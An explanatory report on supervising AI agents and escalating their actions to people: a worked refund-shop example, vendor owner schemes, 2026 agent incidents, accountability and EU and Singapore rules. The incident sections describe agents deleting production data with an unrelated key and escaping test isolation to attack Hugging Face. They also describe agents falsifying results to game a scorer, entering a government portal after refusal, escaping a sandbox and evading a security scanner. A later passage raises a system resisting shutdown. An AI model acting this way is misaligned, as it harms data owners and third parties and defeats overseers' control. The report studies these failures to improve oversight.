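The best result by far comes when the supervisor asks and the finance manager checks. But the $6 and $60 outcomes are both Nash equilibria, which means that neither side gains by changing course alone. At $60, a supervisor that starts asking will be asking a manager who doesn't look, and a manager who starts checking will be examining a refund she can't stop.

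Overman and Bayati's main theorem concerns when it is safe for the agent to ask less. It says that if the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking at some step, the person can't be worse off. This needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a "potential game", in which each player's value splits into a shared part Φ and a private part that the player's own choices can't affect:

agent's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the person's choices

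person's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the agent's choices

The second, called the ask-burden assumption, is that the person's private part doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. The proof is short. The agent's private part stays the same when the agent changes its behaviour, so any gain to the agent comes from Φ. The person shares that gain and, by the second assumption, loses nothing from their private part.

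If both players have exactly the same reward, both assumptions hold automatically, but then the theorem shows little more than that whatever helps one helps the other. A supervisor rewarded for closing requests doesn't share the finance manager's interests. Overman and Bayati allow for small private interests. If these are worth at most κ per step to either player, the person's loss is at most 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99, a private interest of one cent per step allows a loss of up to $4, so the guarantee weakens quickly as private interests grow. The ask-burden assumption is also doubtful if Mitchell and colleagues are right, because being asked would then keep the finance manager's skills in practice.

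A second theorem applies when the players' rewards are identical and at least one safe way of playing exists. Among the ways of playing that never let an unsafe action through, the one with the least asking and checking is stable, meaning that neither player can save effort alone without giving up safety. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two players who learn by trial and error will reach it, since they could also settle on something like the $60 outcome.

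Overman and Bayati did find a good arrangement in their experiments. They built 144 office and household tasks with gaps in the instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without saying for how long. They trained two copies of a language model, one to act as the agent and the other as the person, and tested them on 30 tasks kept out of the training. The agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, while the simulated person checked at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

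These figures are impressive for two models that learned separately, but the person was played by a language model, which doesn't get tired. The simulation also made a risky step safe whenever the agent asked and the person checked. Like the threshold rule, the experiment therefore assumes that the owner decides correctly, so it can't show what an overworked human would do.

A later variant, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), gives each player information the other lacks, so a question can itself be evidence. In the shop, a refund has a 2% chance of being improper, or about 35% if the supervisor flags it. If the supervisor flagged every request, the finance manager would learn nothing from a flag.

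The shop can avoid the $60 outcome simply by having the payment system hold every refund above the threshold until somebody answers. The supervisor then can't act alone on those cases. If the finance manager doesn't look, a customer waits, but the money stays in the shop.

### How do organisations assign owners?

AWS advises companies to sort agents' actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions on its own (the "autonomous" tier). It also carries out medium-risk actions, but an operator is notified (the "notify" tier). High-risk or irreversible actions need a person's approval first (the "approve" tier). The company writes the tiers as policies that the AWS gateway enforces before the agent can act.

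In the shop, looking up an order would fall under "autonomous" and changing a delivery address might fall under "notify". Refunds would all fall under "approve" because they are hard to reverse, but there are far more of them than the finance manager can check. AWS expects an automated first check to leave only the ambiguous cases for people. The tiers sort actions by kind, so the shop still needs something like the 4% threshold to decide which refunds a person should check. AWS also advises companies to log who made each decision, when and why, and to watch the length of the queue. Watching the queue would have revealed the finance manager's backlog within days. AWS leaves the choice of reviewer to the company.

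Microsoft starts from the person. Its system for managing agents' identities and access, Entra Agent ID, requires at least one sponsor for each agent, whom Microsoft describes as a human user accountable for decisions about the agent's lifecycle and access. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* distinguishes the sponsor from the "owner", a technical administrator who manages the agent's credentials and settings. An agent needn't have an owner in this sense, according to Microsoft. (Microsoft's "owner" is therefore not an escalation owner, and its sponsor is closer to one.)

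According to Microsoft, if a sponsor leaves the company, the software passes the role to the sponsor's manager. Sponsors also get a notice when an agent's access is about to expire, and they can request an extension, which starts a new approval. If nobody acts, the agent loses access, which is a sensible default for permissions that may no longer be necessary.

The system is better at making sure an agent has an owner than at choosing a suitable one. A manager who takes over from a departing sponsor may know nothing about the agent. Microsoft (2026) also allows a group to be the sponsor, which has the same weakness as a shared inbox unless the group decides who answers. Sponsors also decide whether an agent should exist and what it may access, not whether it should take a particular action. The shop would still need the finance manager to decide on the coffee machine, and naming her doesn't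 settle who is legally responsible if she gets it wrong.

A sponsor can disable an agent, which blocks its access, but can't switch it back on. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records that Microsoft corrected its documentation on this point in September 2026. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake has to contact an owner or an administrator. This mostly works well, because stopping an agent is usually safer than restarting it, and a second person has to agree that the fault is gone. But if the finance manager disables the refund worker on a Friday evening and no administrator is on duty until Monday, customers with valid refund requests will wait all weekend. The shop should also name the person who can turn the worker back on, and give that person a time limit.

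## What do the agent incidents of 2026 show about supervision?

Four real incidents from 2026 are a harder test of supervision than the invented refund shop, where everyone behaves as the example requires. In each incident, AI agents went beyond what anyone had authorised, and enough became public to ask who or what was watching them, what the watcher could see and stop, and how long someone with the power to act took to do so.

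The incidents can't show how often supervision works, because companies rarely publish reports of actions that a supervisor blocked. Much of the record also comes from companies describing their own failures.

### PocketOS: a deletion that took nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. According to the founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran into a credential problem, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used the key to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the incident to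 24 April.

The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". The key determined what the agent could actually do. Crane had created it to manage web domains, but it allowed far more than he knew. He complained that Railway's keys couldn't be limited to one purpose. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes this but concedes that the sign-up steps didn't make it obvious which kind of key to choose.

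Neither account mentions a supervisor agent. Crane quotes Cursor's advertising about its guardrails against destructive commands, but neither he nor Abdelwahab says whether the guardrails were switched on. Railway's system accepted the request because the key was valid.

Crane noticed the deletion and was posting to Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes, but it was already too late. If somebody had deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard, the deletion would have waited 48 hours and Crane could have cancelled it. Requests from programs had no such delay, though Railway has since added one.

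The person with authority over the data found out almost at once, but he lacked the time to act. An AI supervisor could have given him that time by holding the command before it ran, if it had recognised the danger. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. A supervisor that made the same guess might have approved the command, while one that checked whether anybody had authorised a deletion would have held it. The 48-hour delay helps whether or not the supervisor holds the command.

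The data was recoverable because Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. More than 30 hours afterwards, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could restore anything. He went back to a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday rebuilding his customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Railway's chief executive told him that the company had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The disaster backups had existed throughout those three days, but they were little help to customers who arrived on Saturday to collect their cars.

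### Hugging Face: alerts that reached people who could stop the agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of its own agents, each supposedly isolated from the others and from the internet. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they were mostly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

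The attack came after weeks of warnings, which OpenAI listed in its technical report in August:

| Date | What somebody noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
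| 5 July | After a shared software service failed, responders found that somebody had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI stopped the test and, on 20 July, linked the Hugging Face breach to its own agents |

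The security tools could detect unusual activity on the network, but the report gives no sign that they could stop an agent themselves. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), but it used them mainly to watch employees' use of coding agents, not research runs like this one. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its products, including Auto-review, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

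After the alert of 27 June, the responders worked out that agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff chose to let the test continue, two weeks before the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. People who received the alert could have acted on it, so the view that a supervisor without authority only records doesn't explain why it failed.

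On 5 July OpenAI did use its authority, but the attack still followed. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't then know about the message board or understand its significance, although the responders of 27 June had identified it. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests, and within a day agents had reached the internet by another route.

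OpenAI also didn't end the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish, and Hugging Face reports that it cut off the intruders' access on 13 July. OpenAI began containment a week later.

One agent was a kind of supervisor in that it coordinated work, handing out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the message board while it was active. Agents also developed rules for putting work on hold and vetoing one another's actions, so that they wouldn't interfere with shared tools. None of this amounted to oversight. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack quickly joined in, although their reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as outside their task. Around 95% of the attackers ran on the same research model, so their agreement was a weak check. At least one agent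 judged the activity malicious and stayed out, according to a passage that a reader quotes under the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong.

#### Would OpenAI's newer monitors have stopped it?

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack run it tested. Both claims are plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI ran these tests after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the monitors would raise across ordinary research runs. Its agreement with METR and Redwood Research put the safeguards outside their investigation, so the claims have no independent check.

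An earlier alert might not have changed anything either, given what happened to the one on 27 June. OpenAI's new rules for responding may therefore matter more than the monitor. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building software to end a test when nobody answers an alert.

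Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the test unless somebody shows that the alert is wrong, whereas in June the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The responders in June had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had rated the alert as severe. The hour allowed for the two steps also looks short enough, since the agents at Hugging Face took most of 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrative control of several clusters.

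### Using AI to investigate 1,200 agents

People can't read all the records needed to work out what the agents did in an incident on this scale. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning, often over many millions of tokens. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, sort the messages and select passages for a person to read. They estimate that this used $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free.

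The AI investigators produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which also needed checking. One missed a large amount of the data for a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for transcripts in which agents had falsified the results of their own commands found 96, about 7% of the total. The search missed the falsification by the agent that had founded the main message board, so the true share is probably higher.

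The AI investigators also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One attacking agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent-looking description. The first investigator's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second investigator, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

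GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out and doubt they would have caught it. An investigation that relies on a model it is also investigating has the same problem as a supervisor that shares its worker's model. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would show how much of the leniency came from using the same model.

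Their best check was to draw 100 messages at random from the message board and look for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Because the messages were drawn at random, the check didn't depend on the AI investigators' judgement of what mattered. From it, they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A company that uses AI to review its AI workers could likewise check one of its own records against another, for example by matching a random sample of bank payments to the worker's log.

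In the incident with the falsified results, the agents' reasoning was better evidence for a supervisor than some of the recorded results. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though the steps that set up the falsification were visible and all the examples they found were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, and made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. Agents that expected a supervisor to read their reasoning might write it differently.

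### The Medicare portal: 54 days to find out, 30 more to tell

In June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), it requested some data, was refused, and then entered an old portal belonging to Services Australia, the government's social services agency. It copied unpublished statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system, along with internal files. The statistics were totals without personal information, and the government doesn't believe the agent reached anyone's personal data.

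EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June. OpenAI found it on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done during training, and wrote to the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took 54 days to discover the access and another 30 to notify the government.

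It isn't clear from the public accounts whether anything was monitoring the agent in June or could have stopped it. The delay was probably long because OpenAI was concentrating on coding agents and this was a research model. A supervisor watching the run might have caught the problem without knowing anything about Australian computer systems, because when a worker is refused data and then gets it by another route, that is a clear sign that it lacks permission.

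Escalation failed in the 30 days after the discovery, when OpenAI knew what had happened but the agency that could close the portal did not. OpenAI then emailed its warning to a general address that researchers use to report security flaws, which staff checked once a day, according to a Reuters report cited by Infobae. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the government had no formal notice of the breach until afterwards. None of these accounts names anyone at OpenAI responsible for deciding whom to tell, and by when. Altman later acknowledged to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă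 regulile*.

Inside the government, the message took several more days to reach Australia's cyber security centre, then a minister, and finally the prime minister. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worries in Canberra. An escalation needs someone responsible for it at both ends, and neither side seems to have had such a person ready for this kind of message.

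The government ordered a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. One recommendation is a duty to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains that this would be new, because companies have so far decided for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty. The length of the deadline would have mattered most here, but it was still unclear when the government made its announcement. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery, for example, would have cut the 30 days to 3 but would not have shortened the 54 days.

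Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. He said this was why the state of New South Wales was notified within 48 hours of another unauthorised access. That is much faster than the earlier 84 days, though Infobae's account doesn't make clear whether the 48 hours ran from the access or from its discovery. In that account, the monitoring sped up the warning but did not prevent the access.

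### OpenAI's monitor for sequences of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that the company found and handled itself. A small group of employees was using a new model that can work alone for very long periods. When earlier models hit a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying.

In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only in OpenAI's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

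In another case, a security scanner blocked an action, and the model found a way to continue without triggering it. The model explained what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

The same could happen in the refund shop. Suppose the supervisor blocks a refund because the delivery date is too old. The worker has permission to add notes to the order, so it adds one with a later date. An hour later, it submits the refund again and cites the note. If the supervisor sees only this second request, it finds a recent date and a valid amount. It needs to see all three steps in sequence to recognize that the worker created its own evidence.

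OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. The monitor checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and decides whether to continue.

Leaving the decision to the user limits the harm from false alarms, which is important for a task that may run for days. But the user is also waiting for the result, which may make them too willing to continue. OpenAI doesn't report how often users continued a paused session, or how often they were right to. It also doesn't say whether the monitor finishes checking each action before the action takes effect. That timing would have decided the outcome for the GitHub submission, because a pause one minute after publication would have been too late.

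OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases, the miss rate or the rate of false pauses. Since the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, some replays may not have tested the safeguards at all.

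At least one of the misses that OpenAI describes was a serious mistake, even though it did no harm. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and only a timeout prevented the damage. Similarly, if the shop's supervisor approved an improper refund and the bank happened to reject the payment, the shop should still count the approval as a miss.

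OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. That is encouraging, but the period was short, and the company was still adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less. OpenAI doesn't say who first noticed the original problems or how long it took to arrange the pause, so we don't know how quickly it responded.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. It had therefore been using a monitor that could pause one model's sessions, but the agents in its cybersecurity test ran without the reasoning monitor that it now says would have raised the alarm.

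### What authority could and could not have changed

The table assumes a supervisor that judges well and can hold an action before it takes effect. Such a supervisor would probably have helped in all four cases, but each case also needed something that holding an action doesn't provide.

| Incident | Time until somebody with power acted | What a supervisor with authority could have changed | What it could not have changed |
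|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The founder reacted within 10 minutes; recovery took about three days | It could have held the deletion until the founder answered | The key would still have allowed too much, and Railway would still have been slow to say what it could restore |
| Hugging Face | Staff could have stopped the test on 27 June; containment came on 20 July, nine days after the attack began | It could have paused the agents before 11 July without waiting for staff to agree | If people had restarted the test without understanding the cause, as they did on 7 July, the agents could have tried again |
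| Medicare portal | 54 days to discover the access, then 30 to report it | It could have stopped the agent when it looked for another way in after the refusal | It could not have made OpenAI tell the Australian government, which was a decision for people |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not reported | It could have paused the session before the results became public | It could not have withdrawn what competitors had already read, or made sure that the user decided well |

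## Who answers for what the supervisor allows?

In each of the 2026 incidents, an AI agent took the action, but people and companies had to answer for it. Adding a supervisor agent doesn't change this. A shop can give a supervisor authority over 1,000 refunds a day, but it can't make the supervisor responsible for them the way a person or company is.

### Authority without consequences

DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry". A person with delegated authority knows they could lose their job or professional standing if they misuse it, and this affects their decisions. An AI system has no job or professional standing to lose. Its operators can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down. These controls are useful, but they don't give the system a personal stake in what it does next.

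An AI agent can predict the consequences of its actions without bearing them. DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could finish the run by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but either change might hide a real fault in the physics. A better model would foresee this more clearly, but might still make the change if its developers had rewarded it strongly enough for finished runs. A scientist who took the same shortcut would know that they could personally face consequences for it.

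Developers might one day build systems that care about their own reputation or survival. DeBardeleben accepts that penalties could then work somewhat like deterrence, but he warns that such a system might also hide its defects or resist shutdown. That would be especially bad in a supervisor, because people rely on its reports to find mistakes.

One objection is that we hold the people and companies behind an autopilot responsible for a crash, rather than the autopilot itself, and perhaps that is enough for AI agents too. DeBardeleben thinks the objection is partly right. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but it affects what the agent does only through steps the company takes beforehand, such as limiting the agent's access and keeping evidence for later review. Without those steps, liability mostly settles who pays afterwards.

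Suppose a customer of the refund shop got $150 back for a broken lamp last year, through a payment system the shop has since replaced. He now asks for the same refund again. The worker finds no earlier refund in the new system and proposes the payment. The supervisor searches the same records, estimates a 1% chance that the refund is improper, and approves it. The finance manager never sees the request, because the supervisor escalates only above 4%. The shop discovers the mistake when it does its annual accounts.

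The shop can fix the worker and the supervisor by connecting them to the old records, but neither agent bears any of the loss. The finance manager didn't decide this refund, so it makes little sense to blame her for approving it. She does answer for the refund policy and, if she chose it, for the 4% threshold. If the head of IT knew that the old records were missing and told nobody, he answers for that. The shop loses $150 whatever it concludes about its staff, unless it can recover the money from the customer or a contract makes the supervisor's vendor pay.

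An improper refund can also get through with nobody at fault. If the supervisor's estimates are sound, about one in a hundred of the refunds it rates at a 1% risk will be improper, and the shop accepted those losses when it set the threshold. Looking for someone to blame each time would be unfair. But the shop is still responsible for its choice of threshold, particularly when the supervisor blocks a refund that the shop owes. The shop still owes the money and can't leave the customer to settle the dispute with the software.

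### What happens in a long chain of agents?

The lamp refund passed through two agents, both owned by the shop. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper published in February 2026, covers longer chains of agents that may cross company boundaries. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero argue that a delegator who splits up a task and hands out the pieces also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Both sides therefore need clear roles and limits, a shared understanding of the intent, and some basis for trusting each other.

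In this scheme, liability follows the chain of agreements. If agent A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's mistake costs A money, A holds B liable and B seeks compensation from C. B can't excuse itself by blaming its subcontractor. Firms already deal with each other this way, and it works if each agent is backed by a firm that can pay. It achieves nothing inside the shop, because the coordinator, the worker and the supervisor all belong to the same firm.

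It gets harder to say who is accountable as the chain of agents grows. Suppose the shop's worker asks a delivery company's agent whether a customer has returned a coffee machine, and that agent asks a warehouse's agent. The warehouse has an unopened parcel with the right label, so its agent replies "received". The delivery company's agent passes this on as "return confirmed". The worker proposes a refund and the supervisor approves it, but the box is empty. No agent broke a rule, and nobody at the shop could reasonably have audited an agent two companies away.

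Tomašev and colleagues explain such failures with two ideas from research on human organisations. One is the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without asking whether they are right. For current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and the model complies with any request that doesn't break a hard rule. In a chain of agents, a wide zone lets a small misunderstanding pass from one agent to the next, with each acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question, and then challenge the delegator or ask a person. The delivery company's agent, for example, could have asked whether anybody had looked inside the box.

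In aviation, an "authority gradient" is a difference in rank, experience or ability large enough to hinder communication. The senior person may overestimate what the junior one knows and leave out something important, while the junior person may not voice doubts. Similarly, a supervisor running on a strong model could give a weaker worker a task that is too hard for it, and the worker might attempt it without objecting because it was trained to follow instructions and to please.

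The paper isn't quite consistent about gradients, since it also recommends steeper ones for irreversible tasks such as financial trades. The two positions are compatible if the supervisor's power to stop an action doesn't make it harder for workers to raise doubts. The shop's supervisor should have undisputed power to block a payment, and the worker should be able to report easily that the carrier's system is down.

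Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", set points in the chain where an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. They also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. An agent that owns nothing can't pay for damages, so the first option has to mean that the company behind the agent promises to pay. In the coffee machine case, either the delivery company would guarantee its confirmations or the shop would ask a person before relying on one.

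A record of delegation is only useful if it identifies the agent. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that agents have no natural legal personhood and anyone can copy them at machine speed, so one agent may be hard to tell from thousands of others with the same structure. They propose cryptographically linking each agent's actions to a responsible human, under an authorisation that expires. In the shop's log, "approved by the supervisor" would be too vague. The entry should also record which version of the supervisor approved the refund, under whose authority, and with what threshold.

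Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but don't test it, so they don't measure whether agents can tell which requests they should ask about, or how much firebreaks would reduce losses. They acknowledge that the checks take time and computation, and that for small, routine tasks the overhead may exceed the task's value. A firebreak that required asking the finance manager about all 1,000 refunds would have this problem. A firebreak makes more sense where another company's agent takes over a task from the shop.

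### What do the rules require?

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which incorporates the 2026 amendment, requires providers to design these systems so that humans can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. These oversight measures should be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

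The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the company that uses the system. In the version published before the amendment, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Because these people must have authority, a deployer can't meet the duty by naming a junior employee who watches a dashboard but has no power to intervene. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses certain risks, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

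Neither duty applies yet. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it moved the date for high-risk uses such as employment, education and credit assessment from August 2026 to December 2027. The official text, from the Council of the European Union (2026), gives two dates:

| High-risk system | Date from which the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
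| Systems covered through the EU product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is meant for public authorities to use, they and its provider must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. The amendment lists agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies" in its technology codes for the bodies that check compliance, but Article 14 has no special provision for an agent that supervises another.

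The shop's refund agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories, but the same arrangement would very likely be high-risk if the shop used it to screen job applicants, with a worker agent ranking them and a supervisor checking the ranking.

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. The framework first came out in January and emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable, according to the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Following the framework therefore doesn't release a company from that accountability.

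The current version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), developed by the government agency IMDA, accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends that companies decide which steps need a person's approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether reviewers are still effective. Signs to monitor include how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. For example, a reviewer who has approved 400 requests in a row at four seconds each has probably stopped checking them.

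One of the framework's case studies resembles the refund shop. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, sorted its own IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study illustrates the method well, but it doesn't show that the method catches mistakes, because it gives no error rates.

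US banking agencies' guidance on effective challenge excludes agentic AI, so it doesn't specify whom a bank should put in charge of an agent.

### Can an AI supervisor satisfy a duty of human oversight?

On the wording of the EU Act, a supervisor agent can't fill the oversight role alone, because both articles give that role to natural persons. Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, so one person and an AI supervisor wouldn't be enough. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

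In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did, so a company that relied on people like those testers would be safer if it replaced them with such a classifier. This is a strong argument for using an AI supervisor, but a company that uses one must still comply with the Act, which requires both that oversight be effective and that people be able to carry it out.

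The two aims are compatible because the Act doesn't require a person to review every output. It allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A supervisor agent could be one of those measures:

| What the human overseer must be able to do | How a supervisor agent can help | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and notice anomalies | Flag unusual decisions out of thousands | The person's understanding, which now has to include what the supervisor tends to miss |
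| Resist relying too much on the output | Withhold its recommendation until the person has recorded a view | Independent judgement, since its verdict is one more output to rely on |
| Override or reverse a decision | Hold the decision so that there is still time to change it | The authority to make an exception |
| Stop the system safely | Carry out the stop on every worker at once | The person who can order a stop, including a stop of the supervisor |

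In the job applicant example, the supervisor could check every ranking for signs of bias or missing evidence and hold the doubtful ones for a recruiter, who would have the power to change them. The recruiter would also review some of the rankings the supervisor had passed and be able to switch the whole system off. If she could see only what the supervisor sent her, she would be overseeing a small part of the system, and it would be hard to call that effective oversight.

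### Who supervises the supervisor?

If the worker needs a supervisor because it makes mistakes, the supervisor seems to need one for the same reason, and so on without end. Adding more supervisors soon stops being worthwhile.

Take a supervisor that misses 20% of the improper refunds and stops 2% of the proper ones. Four improper payments a day get through, at a cost of $600. A second supervisor with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would catch 3.2 of the four and save $480. It would also stop about 19 more proper requests, and at $6 per case the finance manager's extra work would cost about $134. A third supervisor would save only $96 and create $117 of work. And if the second supervisor shares enough blind spots with the first to miss 80% of what the first one missed, it saves $120 and costs $120. (Even the good second supervisor would add over two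 hours to the finance manager's day, which she doesn't have.)

Economists found the same regress in human firms. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Alchian and Demsetz (1972) describe two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man worked, so each has a reason to slack. The team can appoint someone to watch them, but the watcher might slack too. They propose giving the watcher whatever income is left after everyone else has been paid. The watcher then loses money by not paying attention, so the team doesn't need a second watcher.

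This doesn't work for a supervisor agent, which can't own the leftover income or care about losing it. In the shop, that income belongs to the owner, who loses money when the checking fails. The regress can therefore end with the owner, even if the owner is no better than the supervisor at judging refunds.

The argument has a gap, though, because a watcher who keeps the leftover income has little reason to prevent harm to others. The owner loses $150 when the shop pays an improper refund but keeps $150 when it refuses a proper one, at least until the customer complains or goes elsewhere. Customers therefore need a way to contest refusals, and liability and regulation have to make the firm bear the costs of harm to others.

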